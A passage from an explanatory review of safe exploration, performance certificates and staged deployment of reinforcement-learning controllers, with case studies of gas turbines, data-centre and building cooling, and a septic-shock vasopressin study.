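Zhu and colleagues tested Q-OCBA on a version of RiverSwim, with rewards of 1, 2 or 3 at the left end. All methods spent the first 30% of the steps exploring randomly. With 1,000 observations and a left-end reward of 3, Q-OCBA found the best policy in 84% of repetitions, compared with 45% for random exploration throughout. A method that takes the action with the highest estimated value in most steps and a random one otherwise never found the best policy, because the actions that needed more data did not have high estimates. When the left-end reward was 1, however, that method found the best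 policy in 95% of repetitions and Q-OCBA in 87%. With 10,000 observations, Q-OCBA found the best policy in essentially every repetition for all three rewards.

An engineer can identify the best policy before having enough data to estimate its value reliably. In the same paper, 95% intervals for the best policy's value contained the true value in only 77% of repetitions when they were computed from 10,000 observations of a policy that swims right 80% of the time. Coverage rose to 93% with 30,000 observations and 96% with 50,000. An engineer who has to certify a value should therefore plan for more data than the selection requires.

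Q-OCBA changes its exploration policy as data come in, and each change may need approval. Zhang and Zanette (2023), in *Policy Finetuning in Reinforcement Learning via Design of Experiments using Offline Data*, use the existing log to design one exploration policy that stays fixed during the whole test, so a safety engineer can examine it before it runs. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Count how often the log contains each transition, and replace every transition below a threshold by a dead end where nothing more can be learned.
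2. Simulate an exploration algorithm in this reduced model, with rewards for visiting uncertain states and actions.
3. Combine the policies from the simulation into one random mixture and run it on the real system.

The dead ends keep exploration within the region we can learn to navigate from the log. For long tests, the number of runs needed to find a policy within ε of the best one in that region grows as 1/ε². The threshold for the old log does not depend on ε, so a log far too small to yield a good policy can still be enough to plan the test.

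If the log is empty, no fixed exploration policy works with a reasonable number of runs. The threshold also measures only how often a transition appears in the log, so a frequently logged transition into a dangerous state will stay in the reduced model, and the engineer has to remove it by hand.

### Keeping every trial safe

In safe exploration, the system must not violate its constraints while it learns. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes this from other safe learning by the requirement that every intermediate policy be safe, not only the final one. Exploration has to stay in states from which some sequence of actions still leads back to safety, because stopping just before an unsafe state is not enough. For example, a turbine whose combustor is already overheating will keep overheating for a while after the experiment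 ends.

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues describe a controller that, before each step, plans a path back to a known safe region and checks that the path respects all limits for every outcome within the model's confidence intervals. The controller may visit an uncertain state only if such a path exists. If it cannot find a new path, it follows the last one it found.

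The first test used a simulated pendulum that falls over if it leans too far. When the return path was limited to one step, the controller stayed close to the safe region and soon stopped learning anything new. Four steps gave the best exploration. With five steps, the predictions at the end of the path became so uncertain that the controller was too cautious again.

The guarantee requires two things that an engineer may not have. The first is a backup controller that is certain to keep the plant safe within some region. On many plants, the existing controller can fill this role near the usual operating point. The second is a set of confidence intervals that all hold at once throughout operation. Koller and colleagues used intervals of two standard deviations in their experiments because the theoretically correct width can be very conservative. The theorem therefore does not apply to those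 experiments, although a safe result is still evidence that the procedure works.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require the policy to be safe in each of a limited number of sampled models, instead of in the worst case over all plausible models. They prove safety with high probability throughout learning, under regularity conditions, and report safe exploration in simulation and on robot hardware. In practice, the number of samples limits the strength of the safety evidence. Safety in 20 randomly drawn models is no stronger evidence than 20 trial runs without a failure, and it is weaker if the engineer tuned the policy on those same models.

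### Bounds before every run

The algorithm in *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) leaves exploration unrestricted. Before each run, it gives the operator a certificate containing an interval for the policy's expected return and an upper limit on how far the policy can be from the best possible one. With probability 1 − δ, the certificates for all runs of the test hold at once, so the operator can check them as often as necessary and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee.

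The algorithm for small state spaces computes two Q-functions from the same data. One is an optimistic estimate for the best policy, and the other is a pessimistic estimate for the policy it is about to run, which takes the action with the highest optimistic value. This policy's return lies between the two estimates at the start state. The best possible return cannot exceed the optimistic estimate, so the policy's return falls short of it by at most the difference between the two estimates.

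An engineer can use the lower end of the interval to decide whether the policy should control the next run. If the lower end is below the requirement, the existing controller runs instead. The engineer can also use the width of the interval to decide when to stop exploring. If the policy is within 0.1 per run of the optimum and the plant has 1,000 runs left, further learning can gain at most 100, which the engineer can compare with what would be lost by continuing to explore.

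Without data, the lower bound on a policy's return is the lowest possible return, so an engineer who forbids every run whose bound is below the existing controller's level never allows the first one. Somebody has to accept some uncertified runs or supply a log from which the algorithm can compute a higher starting bound.

The number of runs can also be enormous. For S states, A actions, runs of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, Dann and colleagues prove that the certified gap exceeds ε in at most about

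$$\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}$$

runs, apart from constants and logarithms. With 25 states, five actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, this is 25 million. The formula covers the worst case and real tests may need far fewer runs, but nobody should plan a turbine test on the assumption that certificates will be tight within weeks.

Certificates may be more useful for detecting when a policy has become worse. Dann and colleagues changed the mix of conditions halfway through a simulation of 4 million runs. The policy suddenly became much worse, and the certified gap rose with the true one. The two had a correlation of 0.94 over the whole simulation, although the algorithm never observed the true gap. Like guaranteed performance, certificates concern the expected return, so they do not warn of a single bad run.

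### When no trial is acceptable

Some systems allow no experiments, because a single failure could kill a patient or destroy the machine. Safe exploration helps only if the engineer already knows a safe region and has reliable intervals around it. One theorem in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins with an estimation phase in which every policy may violate the constraint by a bounded amount. Only the policies after that phase have no violation, although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "zero constraint violation". An engineer who cannot accept violations during the estimation phase therefore cannot use this guarantee.

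Waiting for more data from the existing controller does not help either. Another 5,000 trials of B at the same success rate would provide no data on A and would raise B's bound from 3.81 to 3.87, giving A a higher threshold to meet.

Information about an untried action then has to come from somewhere else, such as a sister plant, a test rig or a simulator with a known error. The value of that information still limits how much is worth spending on it. With 5,000 future runs, perfect knowledge of A and B is worth about 1,000 to an engineer who chooses by average, so a test rig that costs 2,000 cannot pay for itself on this decision alone. It can if five identical plants share the result and the rig is accurate enough.

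If no such source exists, the engineer should compute the certain-optimal policy using only actions that the log supports and that are safe to take. For the plant with A and B, where even occasional use of A is now ruled out, that policy is B. If the requirement were an expected return of 3.9, B's estimate of 4.01 would meet it, but its bound of 3.81 would not. More records of B, which need no experiment, could raise the bound to 3.9 after about 17,000 trials in all, if the success rate stayed the same. If the requirement were 4.5, no realistic amount of such data would be enough, and the engineer would have to change the plant or the requirement.

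## What real installations and approval rules show

Engineers have used learned controllers to run gas turbines and to cool data centres and commercial buildings. None of these installations has a published lower bound on its performance. Researchers have published confidence intervals for a learned rule on when to start a drug in septic shock, but that evidence comes entirely from the records of past patients.

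### Gas turbines

Siemens patented the method for computing certain-optimal policies. In *Method for the computer-aided learning of a control or adjustment*, Schneegaß and Udluft (2012) claim a method that computes a policy and its uncertainty together, with an adjustable "certainty parameter" (the certainty weight ξ). Two of the claims name turbines as the system to control. One variant repeats the learning at intervals, using data recorded since the last round. The patent's only turbine results are averages over 50 runs from the simulated benchmark, and it describes no installed turbine.

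Siemens has also put learned controllers on real turbines. Siemens' press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes GT-ACO, which changes how fuel is distributed among the burners to reduce nitrogen oxides. Lower emissions tend to come with stronger combustion oscillations, which wear out the turbine. In one test, an expert set the turbine by hand for the lowest emissions. Two minutes after GT-ACO took over, emissions had dropped by 20%. Weather and fuel hardly change in two minutes, so this is good evidence of an immediate effect. But Siemens gave no figure for the oscillations in that test, and two minutes is too short to reveal rare failures.

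The best setting depends on the site, the gas and the local weather, so GT-ACO needs a few weeks of learning on each turbine before it may change the controls. Before developing a controller for Dubai's electricity company, Siemens monitored ten turbines of one type for several months. Mirko Düsel of Siemens Energy says in Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines* that the usual learning methods of the time would have needed data from about 100 years of operation, so the company developed methods that need less. According to Siemens Energy's product page *GT Auto Tuner*, the team thoroughly tested the controller at the Berlin turbine plant before its first use in practice, but the company does not say what the controller had to achieve to pass.

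Five turbines at the Jebel Ali power station in Dubai now have such a controller. Düsel reports up to 3.5 megawatts more power from each and up to 10% less nitrogen oxide. A physical model in the controller estimates the temperature at the turbine inlet, which is too hot to measure directly, and compensates for the power lost through ageing. The learned policy adjusts the combustion. The extra power is probably due to the physical model, so only the emissions figure is much use for judging the policy. Both figures are best cases reported by the seller, and an acceptance decision would need the average and the spread.

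None of these accounts mentions a certainty weight, a confidence interval or a guaranteed performance. Siemens may have computed them internally, but no public evidence connects the patented method to the installed controllers. The accounts describe conventional safeguards. In *Autonomous Tuning and Firing Temperature Control for Variable Engine Operating Conditions* (2018), the controller reduces emissions while keeping the oscillations within set limits. The learned policy also supplements the turbine's standard control system rather than replacing it.

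### Data centres

From 2016, Google used software to recommend cooling settings for its data centers, and operators decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. The operators found the recommendations too laborious to carry out by hand, so Google let the software control the cooling directly.

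*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks use thousands of sensor readings to predict the effects of possible actions. The software calculates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence. From the rest, it selects actions that meet the safety constraints and minimise energy use. The data centre's local control system then checks these actions against its own limits before carrying them out. Gamble and Gao do not state the confidence threshold for rejecting an action, or whether anyone checked that the confidence values were accurate.

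They also describe no statistical acceptance test. Their evidence is a graph in which the improvement in cooling efficiency grows from 12% to about 30% over nine months, while training examples rise from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. They attribute the gain to the additional data, but the comparison is with the data centres' own past, so changes in weather, load or equipment could explain part of it. Google restricted the software to a narrower operating range, which may be why the 30% is lower than the advisory system's 40%, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

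*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, which would require a public primary source showing that the controller was more than predictive control. The label matters little for an acceptance decision, because both kinds of controller depend on data support.

### Two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed public account of a real installation. In this later project, Google, DeepMind and the building-controls supplier Trane used one algorithm, BCOOLER, on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They had no accurate simulator and less than a year of logs from the existing controller.

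That controller followed fixed rules, so many settings never changed in the log. Networks trained on that log predicted energy use well without using the actions. If the water temperature setting is always 42°F in the log, a model can predict energy use without learning the setting's effect. But a controller that relies on the model has to compare different settings, and a low prediction error on the log was no evidence that it could.

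Luo and colleagues therefore wrote tests based on what cooling experts knew and what careful analysis of the logs confirmed. For example, two chillers use more power than one when the building needs little cooling, but less when it needs a lot. A test changes only the number of chillers and checks whether the predicted energy use changes as it should. The average error over a few dozen such relationships became the main criterion for deploying a new model. To improve this score, the team reduced the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and accepted a higher prediction error in some cases. These tests don't give a probability that the policy is good, and they can only find mistakes that somebody thought to test for. But they found a fault that the usual measure of accuracy had missed and that would have made the controller useless.

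Once BCOOLER was running, the team stopped training on the existing controller's data, even though they had about ten times as much of it as of BCOOLER's own data. BCOOLER's data was more useful because its actions varied.

BCOOLER represents uncertainty with ten neural networks. Before each decision, it rejects any action for which a predicted temperature, pressure or flow, plus one standard deviation, would break a limit. In 95% of decisions, it then adds one standard deviation of the networks' predictions to the expected energy use and picks the action with the lowest total (a certainty weight of 1). In the other 5%, or about 14 times a day, it subtracts the standard deviation in order to explore.

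One standard deviation is a weak safeguard. If the errors were normally distributed and the standard deviation accurate, a limit that an action only just meets would hold with 84% probability. Three such limits with independent errors would all hold with only 60% probability. The standard deviation may also be too small, because all ten networks train on the same data. If none of their predictions depend on a setting, the calculated uncertainty will be low even where the log contains no information.

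In the field trial, BCOOLER and the existing controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months, which is a better test than comparing BCOOLER with past data. The team excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 13% less energy at the shopping complex and 9% less on the campus. Both controllers broke some of the limits, and BCOOLER kept to them about as often as the existing controller. Engineers had tuned the existing controller before the trial, so the savings over a typical one might be larger.

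Luo and colleagues give no confidence interval for the savings. Each controller ran for about 45 days at each site. If daily energy use still varied by 10% after the adjustment for weather and load, the standard error of the difference would be about two percentage points, and a saving of 9% would be convincing. If it varied by 30%, the standard error would be about six points, and the same saving could be due to chance.

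The system also changed during the trial. BCOOLER retrained every day, and the team corrected software faults and relaxed some constraints. The savings grew over time, but Luo and colleagues cannot tell whether this was due to more data, the software corrections or the autumn weather. The 9% and 13% savings therefore came from a learning system that engineers were maintaining, and a building owner who installed the final policy and left it alone could not expect the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* likewise counts the two trials as field experiments, not as a lasting rollout.

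### Vasopressin in septic shock

In septic shock, an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine to raise it and may later add vasopressin, but nobody knows the best time to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, used reinforcement learning to derive a timing rule from the hourly records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. The study evaluated the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

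In the second group, the rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The rule would also have started vasopressin at a lower median dose of norepinephrine (0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's average reward to be 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). For the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the estimated difference was 15 points (95% interval −48 to 129). Patients whose treatment matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital.

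The rule differs so much from what doctors did that the data may contain too few matching cases to evaluate it reliably. Of the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the doctors chose vasopressin, only 338 received it in the hour the rule recommended. Readers should therefore check the effective sample size before trusting the interval.

The results also depend on modelling choices with no obviously correct answer. The link with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, weighted each part of the reward equally, or reduced the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. The published intervals do not include this uncertainty.

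Hidden confounding could also explain the result. The records did not include the source of the infection or the time when doctors brought it under control, both of which can affect treatment and survival. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that an unrecorded factor associated with both treatment and outcome by at least 46% could explain the whole result. They consider the benefit larger than earlier evidence would suggest, since randomised trials of this type of drug found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04).

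Murray and colleagues also criticise the reward. A death subtracts 20 points and each reduction in norepinephrine adds 1, so more than 20 reductions would outweigh a death (ignoring discounting). The simple rules that OVISS used for comparison were also easy to beat. One added vasopressin only once the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7, although guidelines mention adding it at 0.25 to 0.5.

Two randomised trials are studying when to start vasopressin, but neither uses the learned rule. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes the VASSPR trial, in which hospitals follow a recommendation to start vasopressin when the dose of other blood-pressure drugs reaches either 0.1 or 0.4, though doctors may deviate from it for individual patients. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, lists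 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of July 2026. According to DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the smaller CASPER-Pilot trial will use software in the patient record system to assign 300 patients to early or usual treatment, mainly to find out whether this works in practice.

If the lower threshold does better in VASSPR, that will support giving vasopressin earlier, but not the rule's choices for individual patients. A direct test of those choices would randomise patients to usual care or to care in which doctors see the rule's recommendation and can overrule it. The OVISS researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. Until someone has tested the rule there, it justifies a trial but not a change in treatment.

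### Introducing a policy in stages

An engineer can give a policy control gradually. The first stage may only collect data. GE Vernova's *The Benefit of AI/ML Solutions for Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Efficiency* describes a turbine tuner that begins in a learning mode, which maps the turbine's operating range. People then supervise the building of a neural network model, and the tuner takes control only after the model has passed quality checks. (The company does not call this reinforcement learning.)

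Next, the policy can advise operators, as Google's software did. Operators can then reject dangerous actions, but the results are harder to interpret. If they follow only the advice that looks sensible, the outcomes will be better than if the policy had full control. The engineer should therefore also record rejected advice and compare it with what the operators did instead.

A policy can also run in parallel with the existing controller, computing an action at every step while the existing controller operates the equipment. This shows whether the software responds in time, respects the limits and makes plausible choices. Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER's choices with those of the existing controller, found that some of their constraints ruled out actions the existing controller was taking, and relaxed those constraints.

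Parallel running does not show how the plant would respond to the policy. If the two controllers agree in 95% of five-minute steps and the disagreements are independent, the chance of a whole day without one is about one in 2.6 million, so the log will almost certainly contain no complete day of the new policy's behaviour.

Engineers can limit the policy's authority when it takes control. Google restricted the range of settings. In the buildings, separate rules decided how many chillers ran, because a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours and the model's horizon was only 15 minutes. The buildings' own control systems could also change actions that failed their safety checks. Such limits reduce both the possible savings and the damage from a bad decision.

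### Returning control

In both buildings, the existing controller was the default. BCOOLER could act only after an operator switched it on. Either side could switch it off at any time, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. Control also returned automatically to the existing controller if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permissible action.

The first of these automatic triggers reacts only after something has gone wrong, but the second can act earlier. In an unfamiliar state, the ten networks should disagree more, so fewer actions pass the pessimistic check, and if none pass, the existing controller takes over. This fails if the networks agree by accident. A separate monitor that counts how many similar states the log contains would not depend on their disagreement.

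Such a monitor needs a strict threshold because it makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. If it raises a false alarm in 1% of normal steps, operators will get almost three a day and will soon want to turn the monitor off. At a rate of one in 10,000, they will get one every 35 days on average. The monitor also has to act while the existing controller can still recover, which may be well before the plant reaches a limit.

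A monitor that checks only whether readings are familiar will miss some changes. BCOOLER learned to compensate for a chiller whose temperature sensor read 2°F higher than the main one. It set the chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F, the highest temperature allowed. If a technician recalibrated that sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F until BCOOLER adapted. The existing controller should therefore take over after maintenance until the engineers recheck the policy.

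Performance can also decline without any alarm. To detect this, the engineer can let the existing controller run the plant on one randomly chosen day in ten. If daily energy use varies by 10% after adjustment, a year of such days measures the saving with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the loss of a 9% saving, but the plant forgoes a tenth of the saving on the days the existing controller runs.

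### Who sets the confidence level

Laws and standards largely leave the confidence level for a learned policy to the developer. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Once these duties apply, such systems will need an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime, and suppliers will have to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but it sets no minimum accuracy or confidence level.

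IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety (safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly), sets numerical limits on failure rates. For a safety function in continuous operation, even its least demanding level allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating this in trial runs at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years on one plant. One of the standard's options for hardware also requires more than 90% confidence that the system meets its target. That requirement applies to random hardware faults. For software faults, the standard instead prescribes development and verification methods, which suit a program written to a specification better than a policy learned from data. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, discusses suitable methods but sets no binding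 requirements.

It is therefore usually easier to keep the learned policy out of the safety function. If a conventional protection system trips the turbine whatever the policy does, engineers can certify that system by established methods. The policy then has to meet the much less strict requirements for return and number of shutdowns.

The 2024 guidance on machine learning from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. AMLAS-RL adapts a University of York method for building an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It helps developers organise the evidence, but they still have to choose and justify the failure limit and the confidence level. They can justify the confidence level with the threshold L/(L + G), which others can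 check because developers have to state the loss from each possible mistake.
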